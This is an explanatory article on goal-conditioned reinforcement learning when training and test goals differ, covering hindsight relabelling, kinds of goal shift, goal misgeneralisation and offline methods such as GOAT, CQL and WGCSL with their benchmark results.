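# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning when training and test goals come from different distributions

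## Goal-conditioned learning and how training and test goals can differ

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains one agent to reach many goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it, so a single reward function defines a single task. A goal-conditioned agent also receives a goal as an input, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of blocks on a table, and should act to achieve it. One trained network can then handle many goals, including some that nobody anticipated during training.

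The goals people set for an agent after training often differ from the goals it trained on. A robot arm that practised mostly on the right half of a table may have to work on the left, and a robot that learned to walk short distances may have to cross a building. Goal shift is any difference between training and test goals, or between the pairs of starting state and goal in training and testing.

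### The decision process and its objective

The usual model is a goal-conditioned Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states, actions and goals, a transition rule P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of the next state s' after action a in state s, a reward, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution μ of starting states. A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) gives the probability of each action a in state s when the goal is g.

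The reward is usually sparse, meaning that the agent earns nothing for getting closer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, write it as

r(s,a,g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − g‖² ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The function φ extracts the part of the state that the goal concerns, such as the block's position but not the arm's, and δ is a tolerance. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) used a variant that gives a reward of −1 for every step on which the goal is not met, and its agents learned better from this sparse reward than from rewards shaped by hand.

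The value function is the discounted reward that a policy can expect from a given state with a given goal:

V^π(s,g) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t, g) | s_0 = s ].

The objective averages this value over starting states and goals:

J(π) = E[ V^π(s_0,g) ], with g drawn from p(g) and s_0 from μ.

Under goal shift, the goal distribution p(g) changes from p_train(g) during training to p_test(g) during evaluation. The support of each distribution is the set of goals it can produce. If the start state s_0 and the goal g depend on each other, the relevant distribution is the joint distribution over pairs (s_0, g).

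*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) compares three common definitions of "reaching" a goal. In the first, the agent earns reward at every step it spends at the goal; in the second, only if it is there at exactly step K; and in the third, for its first arrival within K steps. The paper proves that the best policy can differ between the three. In its example, an agent can jump a river, with perhaps an 8% chance of success, or take a slower bridge, and the better choice depends on the definition. A policy can therefore do badly at test because the scoring rule changed, even if the goals stayed the same.

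### Cloning, value learning and the source of the data

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to train such a policy. It takes recorded triples of state, action and goal and maximises

E[ log π(a|s,g) ],

which is ordinary supervised learning with the action as the label. Nothing in this loss measures whether the action was a good one.

Temporal-difference learning estimates values instead. Let Q(s,a,g) be the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s in pursuit of g. For a recorded step from s to s', Q-learning, a standard method of this type, minimises a loss that Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give as

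L(g) = ( r(s',g) + γ · max_a' Q(s',a',g) − Q(s,a,g) )².

Temporal-difference learning moves the value estimate at a state s towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate at the next state, s'. Repeated updates carry value backwards from the goal one step at a time. The estimate at s' may come from a different recording that passed through the same state, so the method can, in principle, combine parts of several recordings into a route that no single recording contains. Cloning copies only what followed s in the same recording.

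Either method can run online, where the agent acts and collects new data, or offline, on a fixed dataset. An online agent can try a goal, fail and collect data about the failure. Its training distribution also keeps changing because, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, every update to the policy changes the data the agent collects. An offline learner is limited to what its dataset covers.

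### Hindsight relabelling and a third distribution

When rewards are sparse, an untrained agent has almost nothing to learn from because it hardly ever reaches its goal. Hindsight relabelling gets round this by treating a state the agent did reach as if it had been the goal. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. This walk is a successful example for "walk to the dentist" and a negative one for "walk to the office".

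Relabeling data with a different goal is valid because the goal does not affect the environment. P(s'|s,a) does not contain g, so the same actions would have had the same consequences under any other goal. Relabeling does make the data off-policy, since the agent would probably have acted differently if it had been given the new goal. The learning method must therefore be able to learn from off-policy data.

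Hindsight experience replay (HER) recomputes the rewards for the new goal and then applies temporal-difference learning. Goal-conditioned supervised learning skips the rewards and imitates the relabelled recording as though an expert had made it. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* that this discards information. If a robot sets out for B and ends at C, it learns from the relabelled recording how to reach C, but not that those actions don't lead to B. Their method also scores each recording against the original goal.

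Randomness in the environment can also bias hindsight experience replay (HER). *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from every start, and gives counterexamples for environments with randomness. Suppose an agent tries to jump across a river and fails eleven times in twelve. Relabelling attaches the goal "far bank" only to the jumps that land, so the jump can look dependable in the relabelled data.

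For goal shift, the important consequence is that the network no longer learns from the goals anyone asked for. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) sets out the two ways of generating data. When a policy acts, the goal comes first and the behaviour follows from it:

p(g) · ρ_π(s,a|g).

In relabelled data the behaviour comes first and the goal comes from the states that followed:

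ρ(s,a) · p⁺(g|s,a).

Here ρ is the frequency of states and actions in the data, and p⁺ is the distribution of later states. Averaging p⁺ over the data gives a distribution of relabelled goals, p_relabel(g), which can differ from p_train(g) and p_test(g). An experimenter who draws training and test goals from the same p(g) can still train the network on goals with a different distribution.

One example is pick-and-place, a standard simulated task in which an arm moves an object to a target. An untrained arm rarely grasps anything, so, as *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) reports, most early relabelled goals lie on the table, and a policy that learns from them may not generalise to targets in the air. The mismatch shrinks as the agent improves and reaches more varied states. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019) describes a way to speed this up by selecting achieved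 goals that are still easy but closer to the target distribution, assuming that a value function carries over to nearby goals.

Training and test goals can also differ in which variables they specify. Many offline pipelines relabel with the complete later state, including the robot's pose and velocity, while the test checks only where the object ended up. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) trained policies with an extra input that marks which variables count towards success. Across five learning methods and five simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 24.5% to 55.0%, compared with 60.6% for policies trained on exactly the variables in the test. In a point-mass maze, where the state is only a position and so has no irrelevant variables, success was about the same with and without the change (47.2% and 47.5%). This control is fairly convincing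 evidence that the surplus variables caused the loss.

*OGBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, has results that suggest making relabelled goals more like test goals does not always help. Policies usually did better when their relabelled goals came only from the future of the same recording than when random goals were mixed in, even on puzzles whose test goals require combining pieces of different recordings. The exceptions were datasets built around short fragments or aimless exploration. Evidently these policies can reach some goals from starting points that were never paired with those goals in training, but nobody has a good explanation of when they will.

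### Why a perfect learner would not notice

With a finite set of goals, the objective is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · J(π,g),

where J(π,g) is the performance on goal g alone. Because the policy takes g as an input, what it does for one goal puts no restriction on what it does for another. The best behaviour for g is whatever maximises J(π,g), and multiplying that quantity by a positive weight does not move its maximum. Modirshanechi and colleagues make the same observation: the goal distribution leaves the value of each goal untouched and changes only the average. A policy that is optimal for every goal is therefore optimal under p_train, under p_test and under any other mixture.

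Yang and colleagues treat goal shift as covariate shift, in which the frequency of the inputs (here, state-goal pairs) changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. This lets them use existing generalisation bounds.

Actual learners have limited data and one network whose parameters serve all goals. They make errors on some goals, and p_train influences which ones, because errors on common goals add more to the training loss. Matthews and colleagues saw a related trade-off when they trained a network to output values for all 512 goals of a game simultaneously. It did well on hard goals but worse than an ordinary goal-conditioned network on some easy ones, which they attribute to the network having to divide its capacity among all the goals.

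Suppose a policy succeeds on 95% of goals on the right of a table and 40% of goals on the left. With a training mix of 90% right and 10% left, its average is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

With a test mix of 20% right and 80% left, it is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%.

The policy has not changed. The 38.5-point drop is the change in the mix (0.7) times the gap in success rate between the two sides (55 points), so it would vanish if either were zero. A second policy that succeeds on 85% of goals on both sides would score lower than the first on the training mix but much higher on the test mix.

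Two methods can rank differently on benchmarks with different test goals. *OGBench* compares GCIQL, a form of goal-conditioned Q-learning, with QRL, which learns a distance between states, in the same large maze. On an older benchmark with one fixed start and goal, GCIQL led by 64% to 37% on one dataset and by 55% to 38% on another. Averaged over five test goals, QRL led by 75% to 34%. The training datasets also differed, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the choice of goals alone, but a single start-goal pair is a poor basis for choosing a method.

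The problem is worse for goals that the training distribution never produces. If all training goals lie on the right, a policy with a training score of 95% could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of goals on the left, so its score on the 20/80 test mix could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The perfect-learner argument doesn't cover these goals either, because a goal with p_train(g) = 0 contributes nothing to J, and a policy can maximise J whatever it does when given that goal.

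A network's performance on such out-of-distribution goals depends on how it extrapolates. Yang and colleagues use a point moving on a plane to show that extrapolation can be easy in principle. The rule "move by g − s, up to one unit in each dimension" reaches any goal on the plane, but training data from one part of the plane also fit many other rules that fail elsewhere. Very rare goals are in practice also out of distribution, because a finite dataset may contain none of them.

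### Six kinds of goal shift

| Kind of shift | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New proportions | 90% of goals on the right, 10% on the left | 20% on the right, 80% on the left |
| New region | Goals on the upper half of a circle | Goals on the lower half |
| Greater distance | Goals up to 10 steps from the start | Goals 100 steps away |
| New start-goal pairing | Trips from A to B and from B to C | A trip from A to C |
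| Broken correlation | Hexagons always pink, boxes always blue | Colours swapped |
| More parts to the goal | A low stack of blocks | A taller stack |

A change of proportions is the mildest of these differences, since every test goal has already occurred in training and giving more weight to the goals that were rare in training may be enough. Yang and colleagues used the semicircle layout for their moving point and placed a second set of test goals on a circle with twice the radius.

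New pairings of start and goal are easy to overlook because the set of goals can stay the same. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) define the difference for datasets collected by several unknown policies β_j. In both training and test, the start s is a state from the data. The training goal is a later state that the same β_j would reach from s. The test goal is a later state that the mixture of all the policies would reach, including states reachable only by following one policy and then another. Combining parts of separate trajectories to reach a goal is called stitching.

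In their maze experiments, plain cloning succeeded on 31% of such tests on average. Cloning with additional goals from a generative model that predicts where the mixture could end up succeeded on 79%. These tests also change the horizon, the number of steps between start and goal. In the *OGBench* point-mass mazes for stitching, the training recordings last 200 steps and a test episode may last 1,000. A low score there could come from the unfamiliar pairing, the extra distance or both.

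The coloured shapes and the taller stack come from *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which also proposes learning a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, as a remedy. Swapping the colours keeps the same colours and shapes but breaks the pairing of pink with hexagon, which no mechanism in the environment enforced. Relying on colour to find the hexagon would not have hurt a policy's performance in training. A taller stack requires repeating a familiar operation more times, so it also takes more steps.

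### What goal shift is not

Goal misgeneralisation resembles the problem of training and test goals that differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may still run skilfully to the corner. The paper proves that if mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the corner still counts as approximately optimal.

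This mouse isn't given an explicit goal and has to learn one from rewards, so the question is which goal it learned. A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal explicitly, and under goal shift we usually need to ask whether it can reach that goal.

Agents that misgeneralise remain competent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours, then placed them in mazes with pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object correctly predicted, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour.

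The two problems can occur together when a correlation breaks. If the colours are swapped and the agent is asked for the hexagon, a policy that relied on colour might pick up the pink box and put it neatly in place. The agent would be competently pursuing the wrong goal, even though the right one was in its input. This failure would be scored as zero success, the same as an arm that knocks everything over, so telling them apart requires looking at what the agent did.

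Changes in the dynamics are separate from changes in the goals. If a corridor closes or a gripper weakens, P(s'|s,a) changes, and so does the correct action for a given state and goal, so even a policy that was perfect in training can fail. Changes in the images, such as a new background behind the same table, alter only how the states and goals look to the agent, and the correct actions stay the same. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (2021) formally models this case because a robot that works from camera images has to handle irrelevant visual changes as well as new goals. If an experiment varies both the images and the goals at once, researchers cannot tell which caused a failure.

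## Goals outside the region covered by fixed data

If every recording in a fixed dataset stays on the right half of a table, the policy's behaviour on the left depends entirely on how its network extrapolates. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that weighted imitation, which clones the data but gives better actions more weight, handles unseen goals better than pessimistic value learning, which deliberately assigns low values to unfamiliar actions. Their test tasks are still useful, but work from 2024 to 2026 casts doubt on their explanation. It suggests that the amount of pessimism was probably not the main problem, and that there are better ways to turn a value function into a policy than the ones they compared.

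### A point moving on a plane

The study starts with the moving point described earlier, for which the best rule is to move towards the goal. The training recordings lie mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. One set of test goals is spread around that whole circle, so the training data covers about half of them. The other set is spread around a circle of radius 20, which the training data doesn't cover at all.

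The first dataset contains ten clean expert recordings, the second ten noisy recordings, and the third fifty noisy recordings. Each cell below gives two success rates in percent, first at radius 10 and then at radius 20, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | 10 clean | 10 noisy | 50 noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 67 / 45 | 29 / 6 | 57 / 10 |
| Cloning with relabelled goals | 72 / 3 | 66 / 12 | 98 / 33 |
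| Unconstrained value learning (DDPG with HER) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 16 |
| Pessimistic value learning (CQL with HER) | 39 / 1 | 52 / 16 | 84 / 75 |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 82 / 40 | 94 / 53 | 96 / 81 |
| GOAT, the paper's own method | 86 / 48 | 94 / 69 | 100 / 92 |

Cloning trains the network to reproduce every recorded action. In clean recordings, each action points at its goal, and the network learns enough of this rule to succeed at radius 20 nearly half the time. In noisy recordings, with only ten to learn from, the network also fits the noise, and success at radius 20 falls to 6%.

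Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. It trains the policy to output the action the value network rates highest. This works badly on fixed data because the data doesn't include most actions, and the value network overrates some of the missing ones. The policy learns to choose those actions, and their inflated values enter the learning targets for earlier states. An online agent would try the actions and correct the estimates, but an offline agent can't collect new data.

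Conservative Q-learning (CQL) attacks this overestimation by adding a penalty to the value loss:

α · ( E[ Q(s,a′,g) ] − E[ Q(s,a,g) ] ).

Here a′ is an action that the value network currently rates highly, a is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the values of unfamiliar actions and holds up the values of recorded ones. In the semicircle data the recorded actions mostly lead upwards, so the penalty mainly lowers the values of downward moves. The resulting agent stayed in the upper half. Yang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 5, but with the clean recordings, success at radius 20 never exceeded 9%.

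Weighted imitation sits between cloning and value learning. *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* (2022) introduced the version in the table, weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning (WGCSL). It relabels the recordings and clones them, but each example's weight grows with its advantage,

A(s,a,g) = r(s,a,g) + γ · V(s′,g) − V(s,g),

which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour from that state. A recorded action that noise pushed away from the goal has a low advantage and counts for little. An overrated action that nobody recorded cannot attract the policy directly, because the policy only ever copies recorded actions. Nothing in the loss penalises an unfamiliar direction either, so the network is free to carry on the pattern "move towards the goal" wherever the goal happens to be.

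In the table, weighted imitation has a large advantage over plain cloning at radius 20 only when the data is noisy. With clean data, cloning scored 45%, WGCSL 40% and GOAT 48%, with standard deviations across runs of 10 to 21 points, so the results are too close to rank the three methods. Extrapolation is also unusually easy in this example, since one simple formula is correct everywhere on the plane and there are no obstacles.

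### A bound that is too loose to predict anything

Yang and colleagues then derived an upper limit on how much value a policy loses at test. Let π_E be the optimal policy and let the surrogate expert be the reweighted version of the recorded behaviour that the learner actually imitates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 2·R_max / (1 − γ)² · [ imitation loss + expert gap + d(T,S) + √( (log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m ) ].

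The imitation loss is the average disagreement between the learned policy and the surrogate expert on the training data. The expert gap is the disagreement between the surrogate and the optimal policy. The shift term d(T,S) is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution T and the training distribution S give to the same set of start-goal pairs. In the sample term, m is the number of training examples and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. R_max is the largest single-step reward.

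The proof first bounds the loss in value by the disagreement between the learned and optimal policies along the optimal route, which gives the factor in front. It then replaces the test distribution with the training distribution, which adds a d(T,S) term. Next, it uses the triangle inequality to introduce the surrogate expert and split the remaining disagreement in two. Finally, a standard result for finite sets of policies bounds the difference between the sample average and the true average. The proof assumes covariate shift throughout.

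Putting numbers in shows how loose the result is. The experiments used rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.98, so the factor in front is

2 / 0.02² = 5,000.

No policy can lose more than the largest possible value, which is 1 / 0.02 = 50. A shift term of 0.01 adds 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 to the bound, which is enough to make it uninformative. On the table with a left and a right half, changing the mix of goals from 90% right to 89.5% right produces a shift this small. If the training and test distributions have no pairs in common, d(T,S) = 2 and the bound is at least 10,000, or 200 times the largest possible loss.

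The sample term is no better. A small network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent 2 to the power of 3.2 million policies. With 250,000 recorded steps, the size of the pushing datasets, the term is about 2.1. Yang and colleagues use this term to justify relabelling, arguing that more examples make m larger. But relabelled examples from one recording share the same states and actions, so they are not independent samples, as the formula requires.

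Even with a smaller constant, the bound could not distinguish a policy that extrapolates from one that doesn't. Its shift term depends only on the training and test distributions, and it assumes the policy could be completely wrong on every unfamiliar goal. In the point example, almost no training goals lie near the circle of radius 20, so the shift term is close to its maximum for every method in the table, yet success with fifty noisy recordings ranges from 10% to 92%. The bound also holds for any policy, however it was trained, so it gives no special guarantee for weighted imitation.

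The formula is still a reasonable checklist of errors to reduce. A better surrogate expert and a closer imitation of that expert should help on test goals whenever the policy generalizes to them at all. Experiments are needed to determine which error matters most.

A second theorem concerns only the shift term. It assumes that the test distribution is unknown, except that its density on any pair is at most k times the uniform density. Uniform training data then minimise the largest possible shift, reducing it to 2(1 − 1/k). For example, if the table is divided into two halves and k = 2, a policy trained on 90% right-hand goals faces a shift of 1.8 when every test goal is on the left. If the training goals are split evenly, the largest possible shift is 1.

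Giving rare examples extra weight makes sense for goals that are rare in the data, but not for goals that are absent from it. Reweighting multiplies each example's probability by some factor, so an example with probability zero stays at zero. For instance, no choice of weights can make recordings from the right half of a table uniform over the whole table.

### How GOAT works

GOAT (Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL) is WGCSL with additions that the theory suggested. It relabels each recorded step with a state from later in the same recording and trains the policy to maximise

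E[ w(s,a,g′) · log π(a|s,g′) ],

where g′ is the relabelled goal and the weight is a product of three factors:

w(s,a,g′) = u(s,g′) · exp( β · A(s,a,g′) ) · ε( A(s,a,g′) ).

The exponential factor gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage. With β = 2, the value used in the experiments, an action with advantage 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one with advantage −0.5. A cap of 10 keeps any single example from dominating.

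The factor ε, which selects data, equals 1 when the advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 when it is below. On most tasks the threshold rises during training to the 80th percentile, so the policy eventually learns mainly from the best fifth of the examples. This matters because different recordings often solve the same problem in different ways. If half of them go round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs a single average action heads straight for the obstacle. Dropping the worse route removes the conflict but leaves less data to learn from.

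To estimate advantages, GOAT trains five value networks from different random starting points and averages them:

V(s,g′) = (1/5) · Σ_i Q_i( s, π(s,g′), g′ ).

The disagreement among the five networks supplies the remaining factor, u. The theorem asks for weights inversely proportional to the density of the data, which is hard to estimate for states and goals with many dimensions. Networks tend to disagree where data are thin, so GOAT uses their standard deviation instead. It rescales the deviation to a number σ between 0 and 1 and sets

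u = min( 1, tanh(κσ) + 0.5 ),

with κ between 1 and 2.5. The weight therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, and the rarest example can count at most twice as much as the commonest. That is a very mild version of what the theorem recommends. When Yang and colleagues sorted 10,000 relabelled examples by u, those with high weights had larger imitation errors and goals further from the current state, so in practice the factor shifts effort towards harder and longer tasks.

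The strongest variant also trains its value networks with expectile regression, which multiplies the squared temporal-difference error by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. With τ = 0.1, an overestimate is weighted nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which biases the values downward. This variant is therefore mildly pessimistic, even though the paper contrasts its method with pessimism. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their approach as optimistic about goals and pessimistic about actions.

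GOAT needs some tuning, since the settings for κ and τ differ across the nine groups of tasks and the paper describes the uncertainty weight as unstable from task to task. Someone who cannot test a policy on the unseen goals would have little basis for choosing these settings.

### Results on 26 robot tasks

The main experiments cover reaching, pushing, picking up and sliding with a simulated robot arm, and bringing the fingers together with a simulated hand. The tasks fall into nine groups, each with one dataset. For the arm, Yang and colleagues recorded a trained agent, added noise and random actions, and kept only the recordings that stayed inside a chosen region, such as the right half of the table or the space below a certain height. For the hand, they kept all the data and varied the range of the test goals.

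Of the 26 tasks, nine fall within the training conditions and 17 fall outside them. The scores are success rates averaged over five seeds, with 200 random goals per task.

| Method | 9 tasks inside (%) | 17 tasks outside (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOAT with expectile regression | 91.2 | 70.9 |
| GOAT | 90.3 | 67.9 |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| IQL with HER | 89.3 | 60.0 |
| CQL with HER | 68.7 | 46.5 |
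| GoFAR | 83.3 | 40.5 |
| DDPG with HER | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Cloning | 59.5 | 21.7 |

GoFAR is also a weighted imitation method, but it does not use relabelling. It scores only five points below WGCSL inside the training conditions, but more than 20 points below it outside them. When Yang and colleagues replaced GOAT's five Q(s,a,g) networks with V(s,g) networks, which do not take an action as input, success fell from 90.3% to 87.8% inside the training conditions and from 67.9% to 51.4% outside them. Testing only on familiar goals would have missed most of this difference. On the hand tasks, however, the V networks did about as well as the Q networks, so these results do not support a general rule about which to use.

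The ablation starts from cloning and adds one component at a time. Success on the 17 outside tasks rose as follows:

| Component added | Success outside (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning alone | 21.7 | |
| Relabelled goals | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Advantage weights | 53.1 | 24.3 |
| Data selection | 62.1 | 9.0 |
| Value ensemble | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| Uncertainty weights | 67.9 | 4.5 |
| Expectile regression | 70.9 | 3.0 |

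The advantage weights account for about half of the total improvement. The uncertainty weights, the only component that comes from the theorem about uniform data, add 4.5 points. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the components are added, but the order would have to matter a great deal to change the conclusion that most of the improvement came from copying better actions.

Yang and colleagues also took policies trained offline on one side of the table and continued training them online over the whole table. The GOAT policy improved fastest, while a policy trained by cloning with relabelled goals learned about as slowly as a randomly initialised network.

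The paper describes the 17 outside tasks as having goals that are absent from the training data, which is not quite right. In four of them the goal is in the familiar region and only the object's starting position is new. Four others move both, and nine move only the goal. Four groups (two for pushing, one each for picking and sliding) contain all the combinations, so they allow a fair comparison. The averages over those groups, calculated from the published scores, are:

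| Method | Nothing new (%) | New start (%) | New goal (%) | Both new (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 64.9 | 38.2 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| CQL with HER | 68.3 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| WGCSL | 87.8 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 55.3 |
| GOAT with expectile regression | 93.0 | 80.1 | 71.8 | 67.7 |

A new start causes a substantial drop for every method, even when the goal is familiar. The 70.9% figure therefore measures robustness to unfamiliar start-goal pairs. On the nine tasks that change only the goal, GOAT's average is slightly lower, at 68.3%, and its results vary widely. It reached 99.9% of goals when the arm only had to move its gripper to the unfamiliar side, but 25.1% when it had to slide an object further than in training. The arm slides an object by hitting it hard enough to reach the target, so a longer slide needs a harder hit, which the recordings may not contain.

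*GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tried planning on four of the same groups. Its method learns several models of the environment's dynamics, simulates routes to goals in the same recording and in others, discards routes on which the models' predictions disagree, and trains the policy on the rest. Planning is appealing for unseen goals because the dynamics do not depend on the goal. A variant also plans during the test, simulating ten 20-step continuations of each of 20 possible first actions. On the pushing tasks with a left and a right side, this variant earned an average return of 34.2, compared with 27.8 for GOAT. The return is roughly the number of steps out of 50 that the agent spends at the goal.

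This comparison is weak, however, because Wang and colleagues took GOAT's numbers from the earlier paper but ran the other methods themselves, and the two sets of runs do not match. In their runs, WGCSL scored 26.1 when everything stayed on the right and 25.4 when the goal moved to the left, while in the earlier paper it scored 38.0 and 22.6. The data, the training or the tests must have differed. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, planning during the test raised average returns by three to seven points in all four groups, but it helped equally with familiar and unfamiliar goals, so the gain is hard to attribute to better extrapolation.

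### Was pessimism the problem?

Yang and colleagues attributed CQL's weak results to pessimism limiting its generalisation. Their scores only partly support this. CQL scored 22 points lower on the outside tasks than on the inside tasks, while WGCSL scored 26 points lower. CQL did worse than WGCSL outside largely because it did worse everywhere. On the sliding and hand tasks, it mostly failed even on familiar goals. In the six groups for reaching, pushing and picking, where both methods learned the training region well, CQL fell from 92% to 64% and WGCSL from 97% to 74%. The methods still differ in these groups, but by much less than the headline scores suggest.

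More pessimism sometimes helped. MSG, which lowers each value in proportion to the disagreement among several networks, improved on outside tasks from 41.0% to 43.1% as its penalty coefficient rose from 1 to 5, then dropped to 39.4% at 7. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) reached 60.0%. It belongs to both groups of methods because it avoids querying unrecorded actions when it learns values and then trains its policy by advantage-weighted cloning. CQL and WGCSL differ both in how they learn values and in how they turn those values into a policy, so comparing them can't establish which difference was responsible for the gap in their results.

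Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue more convincingly in *Generalization in offline RL* that the harm from pessimism depends on whether it lowers the values of all actions evenly. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 9. Subtracting 100 from both gives −90 and −91, so the better action still ranks first. Subtracting 2 from the better action alone gives 8 and 9, so the worse action now ranks first, even though the penalty is much smaller.

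Their theorems make this precise for problems with a symmetry, such as a task that looks the same after a rotation. The theorems apply to a very wide network (infinitely wide in the proof) that learns to reproduce pessimistic values which already pick the right actions in training. One theorem shows that if the values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the policy is also optimal in the test situations with high probability, however pessimistic the values are. The other constructs cases where mildly pessimistic values that break the symmetry work just as well in training but are certain to fail at test.

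One experiment tested the idea on a two-jointed arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. Training used four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and testing used all rotations. Performance stayed close to optimal with symmetric pessimism, even when the pessimism was ten times the largest possible return, but got worse as asymmetric pessimism grew.

These tests use new situations from the same distribution as training, so they do not directly test a shift in goals. The account still fits the moving-point results fairly well. In data from an upper semicircle, upward moves are familiar and downward moves are not, so CQL penalizes downward moves more. Changing the penalty's strength, α, does not remove this imbalance, which would explain why no value of α fixed CQL's failure on the clean data. Fifty noisy recordings cover the possible moves more evenly,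 and CQL trained on them reached 75% at radius 20.

### Better use of the value function

Advantage-weighted cloning, the component that helped most in the 2023 ablation, turns out to be a rather wasteful way to use a value function. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared it with a policy gradient that has a cloning term to hold it near the data:

maximise E[ Q(s, π(s,g), g) + α · log π(a|s,g) ].

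Weighted cloning uses the values only to weight each recorded action. DDPG with a cloning term also uses them to work out how to adjust an action to make it better, so the policy can improve on anything in the recordings. The study found that switching from weighted cloning to this objective often led to substantial improvements, and that the choice between the two frequently mattered more than how the values were learned. The 2023 tests used DDPG without the cloning term, so its poor results there are only weak evidence about the version with it.

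The study also found that a major obstacle in offline learning is how policies behave in test states outside the data, rather than how well they learn within it. This agrees with the 2023 results, in which several methods scored well on familiar tasks but failed on unfamiliar ones.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train the policy purely by cloning, without using value estimates. A separate network learns to estimate values. At test time, the cloned policy proposes several actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. On 30 goal-conditioned tasks from *OGBench*, this raised average success with IQL's value function from 47.9% to 68.5%. Even plain Q-learning, which has no protection against overestimation, ranked the proposals well enough because nearly all of them resembled recorded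 actions.

Their measurements also suggest that weighted imitation does not always stay close to the data. They marked out a region that should contain 95% of a cloned policy's actions and counted how often trained policies left it. The cloned policy left it 6.8% of the time, an advantage-weighted policy 31.3%, and a policy that maximised its value estimates under a cloning constraint 16.8%. In a separate test with CQL, success peaked at a moderate penalty, while actions stayed closest to the data at a weaker one.

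It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to goals outside the data, since the *OGBench* tasks do not test that case. Ranking can only help if at least one of the proposed actions is good, and cloning succeeded on just 21.7% of the outside tasks in 2023. If a cloned policy has not learned how to act on the left side of the table, all of its proposals there may be poor, and the value estimates that rank them are extrapolations too. Running this method on the 26 tasks would be easy and informative.

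### Choosing or creating the training goals

Later work has also qualified the advice to train on uniform data. Yang and Pajarinen point out in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) that pairing recorded states with goals drawn uniformly from the whole dataset produces many pairs in which the goal is unreachable from the state. Methods with a cloning constraint then imitate actions that have nothing to do with the goal.

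They train a classifier to estimate whether a goal is reachable. States that occur later in the same recording serve as known positives. Random goals are unlabelled because some are reachable and some are not, and the training loss corrects for this so that the classifier does not treat them all as unreachable. The classifier's only input is the value estimate for the state, action and goal. Sampling goals in proportion to a score from this classifier improved results on six simulated manipulation tasks, including a gain of nearly 50% on one in which a robotic hand turns a block.

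The conflict with the 2023 theorem is smaller than it looks. GOAT takes its relabelled goals from later in the same recording, so all of its pairs are reachable, and its uncertainty weights only distribute training more evenly among them. The theorem does not distinguish reachable pairs from unreachable ones, so following it directly would mean training as much on an impossible pair as on a useful one. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) likewise replaces uniform sampling with a distribution of training tasks learned from the recorded behaviour, and reports better generalisation to new tasks.

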